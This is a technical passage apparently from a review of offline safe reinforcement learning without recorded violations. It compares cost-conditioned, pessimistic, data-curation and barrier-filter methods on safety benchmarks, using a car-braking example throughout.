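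In a clean log, the cost target is 0 in every example. A constant input can't help predict anything, so CDT learns an ordinary reward-seeking sequence model. Setting the target to 0 at deployment has no effect, because every training example, including the late run, had that same target.

CDT also adds artificial examples for combinations of cost and reward targets that no recorded run can satisfy. It draws a cost target between the lowest and highest total costs in the log and a reward target above anything recorded at that cost, then attaches both to the highest-reward run within the cost target. When every recorded cost is zero, every run is within the target, so CDT always selects one of the highest-reward runs in the whole log. In the car example, this is again the late run.

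If the policy violates the constraint, CDT subtracts the cost from the target. A target that starts at 0 then becomes −1, a value that never appeared in training.

### A few violations among many rescues

Recording a few violations may not help much if rescues outnumber them. Suppose the car passes through the 6 m state 1,000 times with its brakes fully on. It crashes once, and an operator stops it the other 999 times. The log stores each rescue as an ordinary step with no later cost. If the cost is assigned to the state where the car reaches the wall, eight steps later, the crash has a discounted cost of 0.99⁸, or about 0.92, at 6 m. The learned cost value there is the average over all 1,000 passes, about 0.0009. Without the operator, every pass would have ended in a crash and the value would be 0.92.

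The lower figure is an accurate estimate for the driver and operator together, but it is 1,000 times too low for a policy that will drive without the operator.

The feasible value function has the same averaging problem. With h = −1 and 25, the crash contributes about 23 at the 6 m state and each rescue contributes −1. If all the rows contain the same action, the average is −0.98, so the state still looks feasible. The average becomes positive only when more than about 4% of the passes end in a recorded crash.

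Ending each rescued run in the log at the takeover, without marking the takeover as a terminal state, would prevent this. The crash would then provide the only row that starts at 6 m, and the correct cost value there would again be 0.92. But the network would still have to learn that value from very little data. In a log of a million rows, with 256 in each training batch, that row would come up about once in 4,000 updates.

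Older work on ordinary reinforcement learning found that a value function can stop reflecting dangers once they become rare in the training data. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) studied agents that learn from a rolling memory of recent experience. As an agent gets better at avoiding a catastrophe, examples of it disappear from the memory. The network then stops assigning low values to the states that lead to the catastrophe, and the agent returns to them. Large negative rewards did not prevent this failure. It occurred with a standard deep Q-network, even in a toy problem with one continuous state variable and two actions, and the paper reports similar behaviour in Cart-Pole, a simple task of balancing a pole on a moving cart.

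Their remedy, *intrinsic fear*, stores the states that preceded each catastrophe in a separate buffer. A second network learns to predict whether a catastrophe is near. Half of its training examples come from this danger buffer and half from a buffer of safe states, so that the common safe states don't outnumber the rare dangerous ones. The main algorithm then subtracts the predicted danger, multiplied by a constant, from its reward target.

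The number of earlier states in the danger buffer matters a great deal. Lipton and colleagues found that fear did not seem to help when it covered only states from which catastrophe was already inevitable. In the car's late run, the last state from which it could have stopped comes 15 steps before the wall, so a buffer of the last ten states would contain only states from which a crash was inevitable. With a clean log, the problem is more basic than forgetting, because the log contains no catastrophe to put in the buffer.

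### How the methods score on a safe-only benchmark

In May 2026, Xue and colleagues tested most of these methods on the 17 tasks (12 navigation and the five velocity tasks) from which they had deleted the unsafe data. They trained each method with three random seeds and averaged the results over 20 evaluation episodes. They set the cost limit to 0 for methods that need one.

The reported cost is the total cost per episode divided by 10, and a policy counts as safe on a task if the reported cost is at most 1. A "safe" policy may therefore accumulate a total cost of up to 10 per episode. Rewards are scaled so that 0 is the lowest return in the dataset and 1 is the highest.

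The main comparison includes CCAC, a constraint-conditioned actor-critic method. Xue and colleagues say it uses pessimistic value estimates and gives the policy the cost limit as an input. The last three rows of the table come from another experiment in the appendix.

| Method | Mean reward | Mean cost | Safe tasks out of 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 0.36 | 4.44 | 0 |
| CDT | 0.57 | 7.84 | 1 |
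| CCAC | 0.08 | 12.55 | 3 |
| LSPC | 0.38 | 6.99 | 2 |
| CAPS | 0.38 | 4.96 | 1 |
| FISOR | 0.50 | 10.70 | 0 |
| CPQ | 0.39 | 17.58 | 1 |
| BCQ-Lagrangian | 0.43 | 8.66 | 1 |
| COptiDICE | 0.26 | 3.37 | 1 |

No method was safe on more than three tasks, and some policies that were safe failed at the task itself. This can happen because a robot that barely moves rarely breaks a speed limit. CCAC earned rewards of 0.00, −1.01 and −1.51 on its three safe tasks, so its policies did no better than the worst recorded run. CPQ also earned −1.01 on its only safe task.

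One task, HalfCheetah, distorts several of the averages. CCAC scored 97.03 on it, a cost of about 970 per episode, while earning more reward than the best run in the data. Without HalfCheetah, CCAC's mean cost falls to 7.3 and LSPC's to 4.6, close to behaviour cloning. FISOR's mean barely changes, at 10.4, because it does badly on almost every task. But with the complete benchmark logs, Zheng and colleagues had found that FISOR was the only method they compared that was safe on every task.

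FISOR's scores are consistent with its being reduced to reward-weighted cloning. It earned more reward on average than plain cloning and had a higher cost on 14 of the 17 tasks. On the easier Car Button task, its cost was 28.01, compared with 3.32 for plain cloning. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since FISOR also uses a diffusion model. But when Xue and colleagues supplied simulated violations, FISOR's mean cost fell to 0.60, which suggests that the missing safety information caused most of the high cost.

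Xue and colleagues also examined the learned values in Ant Circle, the Circle task with a four-legged robot, which is not among the 17. Without unsafe data, FISOR's feasible value function did not separate the feasible recorded states from the infeasible ones. When trained with a large amount of additional unsafe data, it did separate them. The policy trained without unsafe data pursued reward, left the region that the data covered and crossed the boundaries many times. Cloning recorded actions did not prevent this drift.

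Restoring some of the violations helped only partly. With three random selections of 10% of the benchmark's unsafe data, FISOR had a mean cost between 6.75 and 7.05 and was safe on one or two tasks each time. Its cost on HalfCheetah fell from 16.13 to almost zero, but its costs on the harder Goal tasks were still above 10.

How far these results apply to other clean logs depends on what Xue and colleagues deleted. They describe "removing all unsafe data" but do not say whether this meant single steps or whole episodes. Their definitions suggest single steps, since they count unsafe data in transitions and kept 100 unsafe transitions per task for a separate purpose. That would also fit their aim of keeping states of varied feasibility.

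If they did remove single steps, the approaches to hazards would have stayed in the data and plain cloning would have learned to imitate them, which could explain its cost of about 44 per episode. A log from a consistently cautious driver contains no such approaches. Xu and colleagues expected that training only on a safe policy's data would satisfy the constraint but earn less reward, and some pessimistic methods do stay safe on clean data.

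## When imitating or staying within safe data is enough

An algorithm with no cost information can still keep the car away from the wall if it stays within a violation-free log, because none of the logged paths goes through the wall. Li and colleagues use this idea to make the strongest case that learning a safe policy doesn't require recorded violations. They call the effect a *survival instinct*, meaning that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm learns behaviour it can continue for a long time without leaving the logged data.

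### Leaving the data as a hidden cost

Li and colleagues prove that such an algorithm, whatever reward it trains on, approximately solves a constrained problem that nobody wrote down:

maximise E[Σ γᵗ rₜ]  subject to  E[Σ γᵗ c_μ(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ 0.

Here μ is the distribution of states and actions in the log, and c_μ(s, a) is 1 if the log doesn't cover the pair (s, a) and 0 if it does. This is a constrained Markov decision process with a limit of zero on departures from the data instead of on safety violations.

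Two reward functions that agree on every recorded pair produce the same log even if they differ elsewhere, so the log doesn't show which is correct. The proof relies on this. A pessimistic algorithm produces a policy that does reasonably well under every reward function consistent with the log. One such function subtracts a large penalty λ for every pair outside the data, so a policy that does well under it can seldom leave the data. Li and colleagues show that several existing algorithms are pessimistic in this sense, including ATAC and PSPI, the two they later tested for safety.

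Their main theorem, stated informally, has three conditions:

- the log covers every state and action that the best policy would visit;
- the algorithm is pessimistic enough;
- the data has a *positive bias*, meaning that any policy which stays within the data and does well on the reward in the log also does well on the true reward.

The learned policy then earns nearly the best possible return, and

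(1 − γ) Σ γᵗ Pr(the run has left the support by step t) ≤ O(ι),

where ι is a small error that shrinks towards zero as the pessimism and the amount of data grow. The discount makes this guarantee weaker than it looks for long runs. With γ = 0.99, a policy that always leaves the data at step 500 has a left-hand side of only 0.7%.

For safety alone, the data requirements are simpler. The log must contain only safe states, and some safe policy must be able to stay within those states. Li and colleagues consider both conditions mild, since the behaviour policy need not have been safe and unsafe states can be filtered out afterwards.

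The argument also covers safe-but-infeasible states, which a feasible value function cannot identify from a clean log. Every path from such a state ends in a violation, and a clean log contains no violations, so every path eventually leaves the support. A policy that never leaves the support therefore never enters an infeasible state, even though no row marks those states as dangerous.

Suppose the car's log holds the careful run and the late run without its last row, and the reward is one point per metre. With γ = 0.99, braking at once from 12 m is worth about 9.4 and the late run about 11.1, so an algorithm that counts only recorded rewards ranks the late run higher. But the late run's data stop after 16 steps, about 0.2 m from the wall. A penalty λ for leaving the data lowers that run's value by 0.99¹⁶λ, or about 0.85λ, so any penalty above 2 makes braking at once the better choice. The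 careful run incurs no penalty because it ends with the car at rest, where it can stay.

This depends on how the log codes the ends of episodes. If it marks the late run's last state as a true terminal state, the algorithm treats it as a state the policy can remain in, and the penalty disappears. Li and colleagues had the same problem with walking robots. They deleted the recorded falls before training on altered rewards, because otherwise a policy could fall over and stay within the data forever.

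The second condition can also fail. If the log contains only cable runs, every recorded path ends 6 m from the wall at full speed, so no policy can stay within the data and the theorem gives no guarantee.

### Why cloning fails in the lava grid

Li and colleagues illustrate the difference between pessimism and behaviour cloning with a small grid where an agent must reach a key and avoid lava. The true reward is +1 for touching the key and −1 for touching lava. In the log, runs that touched lava ended early, and all others lasted the full episode. An agent that reached the key could stay there.

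They then replaced the true reward with three wrong ones: zero everywhere, random numbers, and the true reward with its sign reversed. They trained PEVI on each version. PEVI is a simple algorithm that starts from pessimistic values and subtracts a penalty proportional to 1/√n for a pair that occurs n times in the log. It reached the key with all three wrong rewards, while behaviour cloning failed.

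The lengths of the runs explain the result. PEVI gives the lowest possible return to a run that stops before the episode ends, so it favours long runs, which in this log end on or near the key. Cloning uses only how often each action occurs in the current cell, not how long the runs lasted afterwards, so it can take a recorded action at every step and still reach a cell where the data end.

The same thing happens to a car whose log contains the careful run and the cable run. At 12 m, one driver brakes and the other maintains speed. A clone that copies these frequencies maintains speed in half of its runs. In those runs, it reaches 11 m at 10 m/s, where the only recorded action is to maintain speed, and it continues like this to 6 m. Every action was in the log, yet half of the runs end where only the cable could have saved the car. A pessimistic algorithm brakes at 12 m because only braking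 leads to a path that lasts.

Li and colleagues found the same pattern on D4RL, a popular benchmark for ordinary offline reinforcement learning. One of its logs comes from a moderately good policy for Hopper, a task whose episodes end when the robot falls or after 1,000 steps. The recorded runs lasted 457 steps on average, and a policy cloned from them lasted 541. ATAC lasted 998 steps when trained on the reversed reward, which penalized moving forward and staying upright. On HalfCheetah, a running robot whose recorded episodes all last exactly 1,000 steps, training on the wrong rewards mostly did no better than cloning, because the length of a run carried no information.

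Pessimism also has to be strong enough. IQL, which uses expectile regression and has no explicit pessimism, lasted 539 to 631 steps on the same Hopper log with the wrong rewards, little better than cloning. FISOR, LSPC and the usual version of CAPS all build on IQL.

### ATAC and PSPI without cost labels

ATAC and PSPI each train two networks, a critic and a policy, against each other. The critic learns values that fit the recorded transitions but make the current policy look as bad as possible, and the policy learns to do better under those values. ATAC's critic lowers the policy's value relative to that of the recorded actions, whereas PSPI's critic lowers the policy's value directly. A setting β controls how closely the critic must fit the data, and so how pessimistic it can be.

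To test whether this is enough for safety, Li and colleagues used 16 navigation tasks from the DSRL benchmark: Goal, Button, Push and Circle, each with two robots and two levels of difficulty. They deleted every transition with a non-zero cost and trained both algorithms on the remaining data, using rewards but no cost labels. A policy counted as safe if its cost per episode was at most 34.29, the harmonic mean of the benchmark's usual limits of 20, 40 and 80.

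The baseline for each task was the best result published with the benchmark, excluding behaviour cloning. The algorithms behind these results had trained on the full logs, including violations and cost labels.

| | ATAC | PSPI | Best published result for each task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe on the 12 Goal, Button and Push tasks | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| Safe on the 4 Circle tasks | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cost per episode on the Circle tasks | 96 to 204 | 82 to 205 | 24 to 87 |

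On the first 12 tasks, ATAC trained on data without violations did better than the specialised algorithms trained on data with them. Its worst result on those tasks was a cost of 79 on the harder Point Goal task. Both algorithms failed badly on Circle. Li and colleagues suspect that the Circle logs are difficult for any method, since the published algorithms also struggled with them.

For each task, Li and colleagues tried four values of β, ran the resulting policies in the simulator and measured their costs. They kept the safe policy with the highest reward or, if none was safe, the one with the lowest cost. An operator who cannot risk accidents cannot choose β this way. The procedure also favours policies that only just meet the cost limit, and five of ATAC's nine passing costs were between 94% and 100% of that limit.

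### Whole episodes or fragments

Cloning can do much better than it did in the lava grid if someone chooses the right data. In *Certified Safety Curation*, Haroon and Fleming (2026) compared several ways of cleaning a log before cloning it. They used the full benchmark logs for the five velocity tasks and ten navigation tasks. They counted an episode as safe if its total cost was at most 20 for velocity tasks or 25 for navigation tasks, so a safe episode could still include a couple of dozen violating steps.

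Cloning all the data stayed within the limit on two of the 15 tasks. Cloning only the safe episodes, in full, did so on 12. Cloning only the safe segments, which are short stretches cut from the episodes, did so on only two, even though every segment had a correct safety label.

Cloning only the safe segments led to a higher cost than cloning everything on all ten navigation tasks. On the easier Car Button task, for example, the cost was 80 with safe segments and 43 with all the data. On four of the five velocity tasks, cloning the safe segments led to a lower cost. This makes sense because a robot that runs slowly enough for a short stretch can usually keep doing so, whereas a robot heading for a hazard can't safely continue.

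The late run shows how filtering by segment can fail. If the run is split into segments of five steps, the first three segments have no cost, and only the last, with steps 16 and 17, contains the crash. Filtering by segment therefore keeps 15 of the 17 steps, including the three in which the driver held the speed for too long, while filtering by episode discards the whole run. Haroon and Fleming explain the benchmark results in the same way, arguing that avoiding a hazard takes a series of coordinated actions, which selecting by segment breaks up. In the navigation tasks, the filter probably also does harm by deleting examples of robots driving out of a hazard zone, so a clone that strays into one will have learned little about how to leave.

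A softer alternative is to keep every step but give the safe ones more weight. Haroon and Fleming prove that this can fail no matter how much good data the log contains. In their example, an agent walks down a corridor and chooses between a safe and a risky action at each step. Suppose a fifth of the recorded runs come from an expert who is always safe, and in the rest the agent picks the safe action 70% of the time. The safe action then makes up 76% of the log at every step. A cloned policy picks the safe action with that probability at each step independently, so it gets through ten steps without a risky action only 6% of the time. Giving safe actions 20 times the weight of risky ones raises this to 86%, but the figure falls to 21% over 100 steps and to almost zero over 1,000. Cloning only the runs without a risky action gives a policy that always picks the safe action.

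The proof doesn't show that segments are needed, however, because deleting every risky step would also solve the corridor. In the corridor, each step's cost comes from the action taken at that step. The car's cost comes from an earlier mistake, which stays in the log if only the costly step is deleted.

A similar problem may explain why ATAC and PSPI failed on the Circle tasks. On the easier Point Circle task, ATAC had a cost of 96 after Li and colleagues deleted the costly steps, while cloning whole safe episodes gave a cost of 5. The learning algorithms differ, so the deletion may not be the only reason for the gap. But Haroon and Fleming found that an episode's reward and cost are strongly correlated in the two Point Circle logs, at 0.89 and 0.84, compared with at most 0.50 on their other tasks. The most rewarding paths mostly cross the walls, and deleting only the costly steps leaves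 the approaches to those walls in the data.

### Where safe episodes were not enough

Cloning whole safe episodes failed on the harder Point Button task (cost 33), the harder Point Circle task (cost 44) and the Swimmer velocity task (cost 37).

Haroon and Fleming conclude that the Point Button and Point Circle logs contain no subset that is safe to clone, but their appendix has some exceptions. A filter trained on 400 labeled episodes kept the cost on the harder Point Circle task at 13, and one trained on 100 just passed on the harder Point Button task. On both tasks, filters trained on other numbers of labels failed, with no clear pattern. The logs may therefore contain usable behaviour that neither an episode's total cost nor a small set of labels reliably identifies.

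Swimmer has a different problem. A clone trained on a selection of episodes, only 14.5% of which exceeded the limit, had a cost of 59. A clone trained on a larger selection, ranked by the same scoring method, had a cost of 15. The smaller selection apparently left out data the clone needed. Results also varied widely between training runs, so some of the cost comes from copying errors rather than unsafe examples.

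Yes-or-no safety labels add to the difficulty near the limit. If the limit is 20, episodes with costs of 0 and 19 get the same label, and a policy that imitates both may end up with a cost slightly above 20.

Even where filtering worked, it usually reduced the reward. On the easier Point Goal task, cloning only safe episodes cut the cost from 37 to 13 and the reward from 17.5 to 10.4. On a simulated drone task from BulletSafetyGym, it cut the cost to zero but lowered the reward from 383 to 160.

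### A certificate for the training data

Cloning whole safe episodes requires a label for every episode. Haroon and Fleming's own method needs far fewer. It first learns a safety score for states from comparisons between pairs of short clips, each marked only with which clip is safer. It then averages the score over each episode and keeps the episodes above some threshold. To choose the threshold, somebody labels 200 randomly drawn episodes as within the limit or over it, and a statistical procedure called *Learn-then-Test* uses these labels as follows:

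1. Start with a strict threshold that keeps the top 15% of episodes. About 30 of the 200 labeled episodes will be among them.
2. Test the hypothesis that more than a quarter of the kept episodes are over the limit. With 30 labels, the test rejects this hypothesis if at most four of the 30 are over.
3. If the test rejects it, lower the threshold by one notch and test again. Stop at the first threshold that fails, and use the last one that passed.
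4. If the very first threshold fails, refuse to issue a certificate.

The chance that this procedure certifies a selection with more than 25% unsafe episodes is at most 10%. Haroon and Fleming checked this by redrawing the labels 2,000 times for each setting, and the highest rate of false certificates was 7.8%.

The bound applies to the training data, not to the cloned policy's cost. For Swimmer, 14.5% of the selected episodes were unsafe, well under the 25% target, but the cloned policy still had almost three times the permitted cost. The 10% is also a share of all draws, including refusals. For Ant, the procedure issued a certificate in fewer than 1% of draws, and every certificate was wrong. A certificate is therefore weak evidence when the procedure refuses on nearly every draw from a log.

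The method certified its selection on only four of the 15 tasks: HalfCheetah, Walker2d and the easier Goal task for each robot. On the other 11, it returned a small selection and reported that it had no certificate. Policies cloned from the selections, certified or not, stayed within the limit on 12 tasks and failed on the same three as policies cloned from all the safe episodes.

Other algorithms can also train on a certified selection. On the two certified Goal tasks, the Constrained Decision Transformer had a cost of about 37 when it trained on the full logs. When Haroon and Fleming retrained it on certified selections from all four tasks, its cost stayed within the limit in all 36 runs. But its reward on the easier Car Goal task fell from 26 to 7.5.

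On a log without violations, the procedure's certificate would mean very little. All 200 labels would be within the limit, so every threshold would pass and the selection could include any number of cable runs. There would also be no comparisons to train the score on, because Haroon and Fleming derived them from recorded costs and skipped ties. People would instead need to judge which clips look more dangerous and count an intervention as a failure. Haroon and Fleming simulated mistakes in the comparisons but did not use human judges.

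### Why the results on safe-only data disagree

These successes seem to contradict Xue and colleagues, who found behaviour cloning safe on none of their 17 tasks with safe-only data. Much of the disagreement comes from which data the researchers deleted, which algorithms they trained and how much unsafe behaviour they allowed.

The table compares the costs of the clones to show the effect of the deletion. It covers the eight tasks that appear in both Haroon and Fleming's and Xue and colleagues' experiments on cloning navigation data. The last column is the clone that Xue and colleagues trained after removing "all unsafe data", with its cost converted to the total per episode.

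| Task | Everything | Safe segments | Whole safe episodes | "All unsafe data" removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal, easier | 37 | 39 | 13 | 33 |
| Point Goal, harder | 77 | 81 | 21 | 81 |
| Car Goal, easier | 22 | 31 | 9 | 22 |
| Car Goal, harder | 38 | 46 | 16 | 30 |
| Point Button, easier | 51 | 53 | 20 | 52 |
| Point Button, harder | 67 | 73 | 33 | 67 |
| Car Button, easier | 43 | 80 | 22 | 33 |
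| Car Button, harder | 45 | 64 | 22 | 46 |

On every task, the clone trained by Xue and colleagues is closer to a clone trained on all the data than to one trained only on whole safe episodes. Removing the unsafe data therefore hardly changed what cloning learned, which supports the reading that they deleted single steps rather than whole episodes. But the two studies trained their clones separately, so small differences between the columns mean little.

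Li and colleagues did delete single steps where violations occurred, and ATAC still passed on nine tasks. According to their theory, a pessimistic algorithm treats each resulting gap as a place where the data run out, so it assigns less value to the steps leading up to it. Cloning has no such mechanism. Most of the other methods that Xue and colleagues tested also keep the next action close to a recorded one, without penalizing it for leading to a place where the data run out.

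CCAC doesn't fit this explanation well. It uses pessimistic value estimates, yet it had the highest average cost in the main comparison by Xue and colleagues. They attribute this to the policy drifting away from the data, which pessimism is supposed to prevent. The result doesn't contradict the survival-instinct theorem, because the proofs don't cover CCAC, but it does show that a method can be pessimistic in some respect and still produce a policy that drifts from the data.

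The cost limits differ even more than the methods do. Li and colleagues allowed 34.29 per episode, Haroon and Fleming 20 or 25, and Xue and colleagues only 10. On the 12 navigation tasks that Li and colleagues share with Xue and colleagues, ATAC was counted safe on nine and the safe-only clone on none, but their average costs were much closer, at 36 and 42. ATAC's lowest cost on any task was 17, so it would have failed every task under a limit of 10. It might have come closer if Li and colleagues had chosen β for that limit, because their procedure accepted any cost up to 34.29 in exchange for more reward.

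Cloning can work even under a strict limit. On five BulletSafetyGym tasks with a limit of 10, Haroon and Fleming's policies cloned from whole safe episodes all stayed within it, although those episodes last only 100 to 300 steps, compared with 1,000 in most of the navigation tasks.

Xue and colleagues did not use ATAC or PSPI as baselines, so nobody has compared the two positions directly on their safe-only logs. A fair comparison would train both algorithms on those 17 logs, apply the limit of 10, and choose β without measuring costs in the simulator.

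## Treating unfamiliar states as unsafe

ATAC and PSPI make the policy itself conservative during training. Safe-only data can also be used to train a separate filter, which checks each action during deployment and overrides any that would lead outside the support of the data. The filter can be used with any policy, including one trained without regard to safety.

### One step of a barrier filter

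Many of these filters use a *control barrier function*, a tool from control theory. It gives each state s a number B(s) that satisfies two conditions:

- the sign condition: B(s) is zero or positive inside a chosen safe set and negative outside it;
- the decrease condition: from every state in the safe set, at least one action keeps dB/dt ≥ −ρB(s), where ρ is a positive constant.

B has the opposite sign to h, so positive values now mean safe. The condition lets B fall quickly while it is large, but only more and more slowly as it approaches zero. At zero, B cannot fall at all, so the system stays in the safe set as long as the controller keeps choosing actions that meet the condition.

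For the car, a suitable B is the distance that would remain after full braking, d − v²/10, where d is the distance to the wall. With ρ = 1 and a decision every 0.1 s, B may lose at most 10% per step. Suppose the car is 12 m from the wall at 10 m/s, so B = 2, and the policy proposes holding the speed. The filter then does the following:

1. It predicts the next state. The car would be at 11 m and still doing 10 m/s, so B would be 1.
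2. It compares this value with the limit. B has to stay at or above 1.8, so the proposal fails.
3. It looks for the permitted action closest to the proposal. Braking at about 4 m/s² leaves B at 1.8, so the filter applies that instead.

At 20 m, the same proposal would barely pass, because B would go from 10 to 9. At 6 m, B is −4, and the car is already outside the safe set.

This barrier depends on knowing where the wall is and how hard the car can brake. A barrier learned from safe driving has neither piece of information, so researchers often treat the edge of the data as if it were the wall. (Others first infer a constraint from the recorded behaviour and train the barrier on that.)

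### Drawing the boundary around the data

Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues (2023), in *In-Distribution Barrier Functions*, train a barrier on safe runs alone. A network can't learn the sign condition without negative examples, so they manufacture some:

1. Clone the behaviour policy with a network that outputs a probability density over actions for each state.
2. At each logged state, draw random actions and keep those whose density is below a threshold.
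3. Use a dynamics model learned from the same log to predict where each of these actions would lead after one time step.
4. Label the predicted states unsafe and the logged states safe.
5. Train B to be positive on the safe states and negative on the unsafe ones, and to meet the decrease condition for every recorded action.

Predicting only one step ahead keeps the artificial examples close to the data, where the boundary between safe and unsafe states must lie. The method needs recorded actions and a dynamics model but no examples labeled unsafe.

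Castañeda and colleagues tested the filter on two simulated tasks with camera images as input. In the first, a round robot moved about a room with a square obstacle, under a controller that only headed for its goal. The filter had learned from 5,000 two-second runs of random movement without a collision. It reduced the share of time the robot spent in collision or outside the room from 46.7% to 0.3%. In the second task, a controller drove a car straight ahead in a corridor with four corners. The filter, which had learned from 450 five-second stretches of human driving, reduced the share of time the car spent in contact with a wall from 81.0% to 1.6%.

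A simpler filter that only rejected actions with low density under the clone reached 2.5% and 8.8% at its strictest setting. It also changed the controller's actions far more. The barrier has no guarantee, though, because training encourages the two conditions only at the sampled points.

### Looking ahead to where the data end

A filter that checks only whether the next action is familiar has the same weakness as cloning. If the log contains the careful run and the cable run, the filter permits holding the speed at 12 m. This leads to 6 m, where no familiar action is left.

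Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Density Models*, give each state and action a score that takes this into account:

G(s, a) = min over later actions of max over t ≥ 0 of [−log P(sₜ, aₜ)].

P is the density of state-action pairs in the log, so −log P is large for rare pairs. G(s, a) is the highest value of −log P that the system reaches from (s, a) onward if the controller keeps that value as low as possible. A filter permits action a in state s only if G(s, a) ≤ −log c, where c is a chosen minimum density. Kang and colleagues prove that, if G is exact and the system is deterministic, some sequence of later actions then keeps the density at or above c forever.

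They learn G with the update

G(s, a) ← max{−log P(s, a), γ min G(s′, a′)},

where the minimum is over the next actions a′. This is almost the recursion of the feasible value function, with unfamiliarity in place of h. In the example it gives holding the speed at 12 m a high score and braking a low one. Training needs recorded actions and next states, but neither unsafe labels nor a dynamics model.

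Kang and colleagues used G to limit the choices of a planner that relied on a learned dynamics model. They tested it on a hopping robot (8.5 million recorded steps), a lunar lander (1.65 million) and a simulated diabetic patient (1 million). On all three tasks, the planner did better with G than with a plain density limit, a limit on the disagreement between several dynamics models, or no limit. However, the hopper and lander runs could end early in failure, and the researchers assigned these end points an artificially low density, so these two tests used some information about failure.

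### Uncertainty in a learned world model

Newer filters for robots that see through cameras look ahead using a *world model*, a network that compresses images into an internal state and predicts how actions change it. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) presents UNISafe, a filter that treats high uncertainty in the world model as a failure.

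World models can turn an unfamiliar situation into a familiar one. In one example, the training data contained no case of a simulated car entering a certain forbidden region. When the model predicted such a drive, the car jumped out of the region to a safe place. Checking whether the predicted state looks familiar would not reveal this error, so UNISafe measures the uncertainty of the transition instead:

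1. Train several networks to predict the next internal state from the current one and the action, each with a mean and a spread.
2. Measure their disagreement as the entropy of the combined prediction minus the average entropy of the separate ones. The subtraction removes noise that all the networks expect and leaves the uncertainty that comes from missing data.
3. Choose a threshold using held-out runs, by a statistical method called *conformal prediction*, so that few new runs of the same kind would exceed it on more than a small share of their steps.
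4. Count every transition above the threshold as a failure, along with any failures labelled in the data. Then estimate the worst future outcome under the safest actions.
5. During deployment, let the policy's action through if the predicted next state has a value above a small margin. Otherwise apply the safest action.

The threshold in step 3 limits false alarms on familiar data. It does not limit how many dangerous transitions fall below it.

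Seo and colleagues tested UNISafe on a simulated car that moves at constant speed and can only steer. The log held 1,000 runs, none of which entered the forbidden zone. They knew the true dynamics, so they could compute which states were safe, taking into account whether the car could still turn away. The filter classified 93% of the safe states and 95% of the unsafe ones correctly. When they judged familiarity from the predicted internal state alone, the share of unsafe states classified correctly fell to 56%. Raising the calibrated threshold by 0.3 reduced that share to 43%, so the result depends heavily on the calibration.

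Results were weaker on a harder task, in which a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three while keeping the top block on the stack. The table shows the outcomes over 1,000 random starting conditions.

| Filter | Failed | Ran out of time | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 1% | 58% |
| Labelled failures, no uncertainty | 30% | 1% | 68% |
| Uncertainty, successful runs only | 28% | 1% | 71% |
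| Labelled failures and uncertainty | 20% | 8% | 72% |

The filter trained only on successful runs prevented about a third of the failures. Seo and colleagues conclude that detecting unfamiliar situations from such data is not enough in complex settings. The filter halved the failure rate only when it was also trained on recorded failures. Their test on a real robot arm playing Jenga also used recorded failures, which made up 90 of the 720 training runs.

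### Barriers that still need to know what is unsafe

Tabbara and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, train on states labelled safe or unsafe and treat unfamiliar states more gently. They adapt a penalty from conservative Q-learning, an offline algorithm that lowers the estimated value of actions missing from the log. At each safe logged state, they draw random actions and predict the next states s′ᵢ with a learned dynamics model. They then add to the training loss

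τ ln Σ exp(B(s′ᵢ)/τ),

a smooth version of the highest B among those states, where τ controls the smoothness. This lowers B away from the data without labelling anything unsafe, so a harmless state close to the data can keep a positive value.

They used this *conservative control barrier function* to filter the actions of five controllers on the Swimmer and Hopper velocity tasks. The table shows the average total cost per episode, where a cost below 20 counts as safe.

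| Filter | Swimmer | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 15 |
| Learned barrier without the penalty | 47 | 8 |
| Conservative barrier | 12 | 6 |
| In-distribution barrier | 102 | 45 |

The conservative barrier reduced the average reward only slightly, but the in-distribution barrier raised the controllers' average cost to about three times its unfiltered level. Tabbara and Sibai found that the in-distribution barrier also failed on a simple navigation task. They attribute this to logged runs lying close together, so that the artificial "unsafe" states of one run overlap with the safe states of another and the network receives contradictory labels. This comparison comes from the designers of a rival method, but they tried several density thresholds and a larger network, and the average cost never fell below that of the unfiltered controllers.

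*V-OCBF* (Tayal, Tayal and colleagues, 2025) avoids artificial actions when training the barrier. It assumes a known function ℓ(s) that is negative when a state violates the constraint, such as the distance to an obstacle minus its radius. It trains the barrier much as FISOR trains its feasible value function, but with the signs reversed. Expectile regression again keeps the estimates within the recorded actions. Unlike FISOR, V-OCBF uses the trained barrier in a filter. It needs a learned dynamics model only during deployment, to predict how the proposed action would change B.

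Tayal and colleagues combined several barriers with a cloned policy in a simulation of a vehicle avoiding an obstacle. The cloned policy alone was safe in only 48.9% of episodes. Adding V-OCBF raised this to 98.3%, compared with 93.6% for the conservative barrier and 92.9% for the in-distribution barrier. FISOR, which has no separate filter, reached 95.8%. Training the barrier through a learned dynamics model gave 94.6%, which supports their decision to keep the model out of training.

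The in-distribution barrier did much better here than in Tabbara and Sibai's tests, so its success depends on the task and the data. But the vehicle's log came from random controls and random starting points throughout the space, including the area around the obstacle, so it was not a safe-only dataset.

Both newer barriers need recorded violations to place the boundary between safe and unsafe states. Without them, the point where the conservative barrier's B crosses zero depends on how heavily the designer weights the penalty. V-OCBF fails in the same way as FISOR, giving every logged state a positive B, including that of the car at 6 m.

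The requirements of the five methods differ as follows.

| Method | Information about violations | Dynamics model | Recorded actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution barrier | None | For training and filtering | Yes |
| Lyapunov density model | None, though two tests used some | None for the score itself | Yes |
| UNISafe | Optional failure labels | A world model, for training and filtering | Yes |
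| Conservative barrier | Safe and unsafe labels | For training and filtering | Yes |
| V-OCBF | A known safety function | For filtering only | Only to learn the dynamics |

### When the unfamiliar state is harmless

If a driver always starts braking 30 m from the wall, at half strength, the log has no record of a car going 10 m/s at 25 m. A filter trained on this log treats that state as unsafe, although the car could still stop with 15 m to spare. The filter also treats full braking as unfamiliar, because the driver never braked that hard, so in an emergency it could reject the safest action available.

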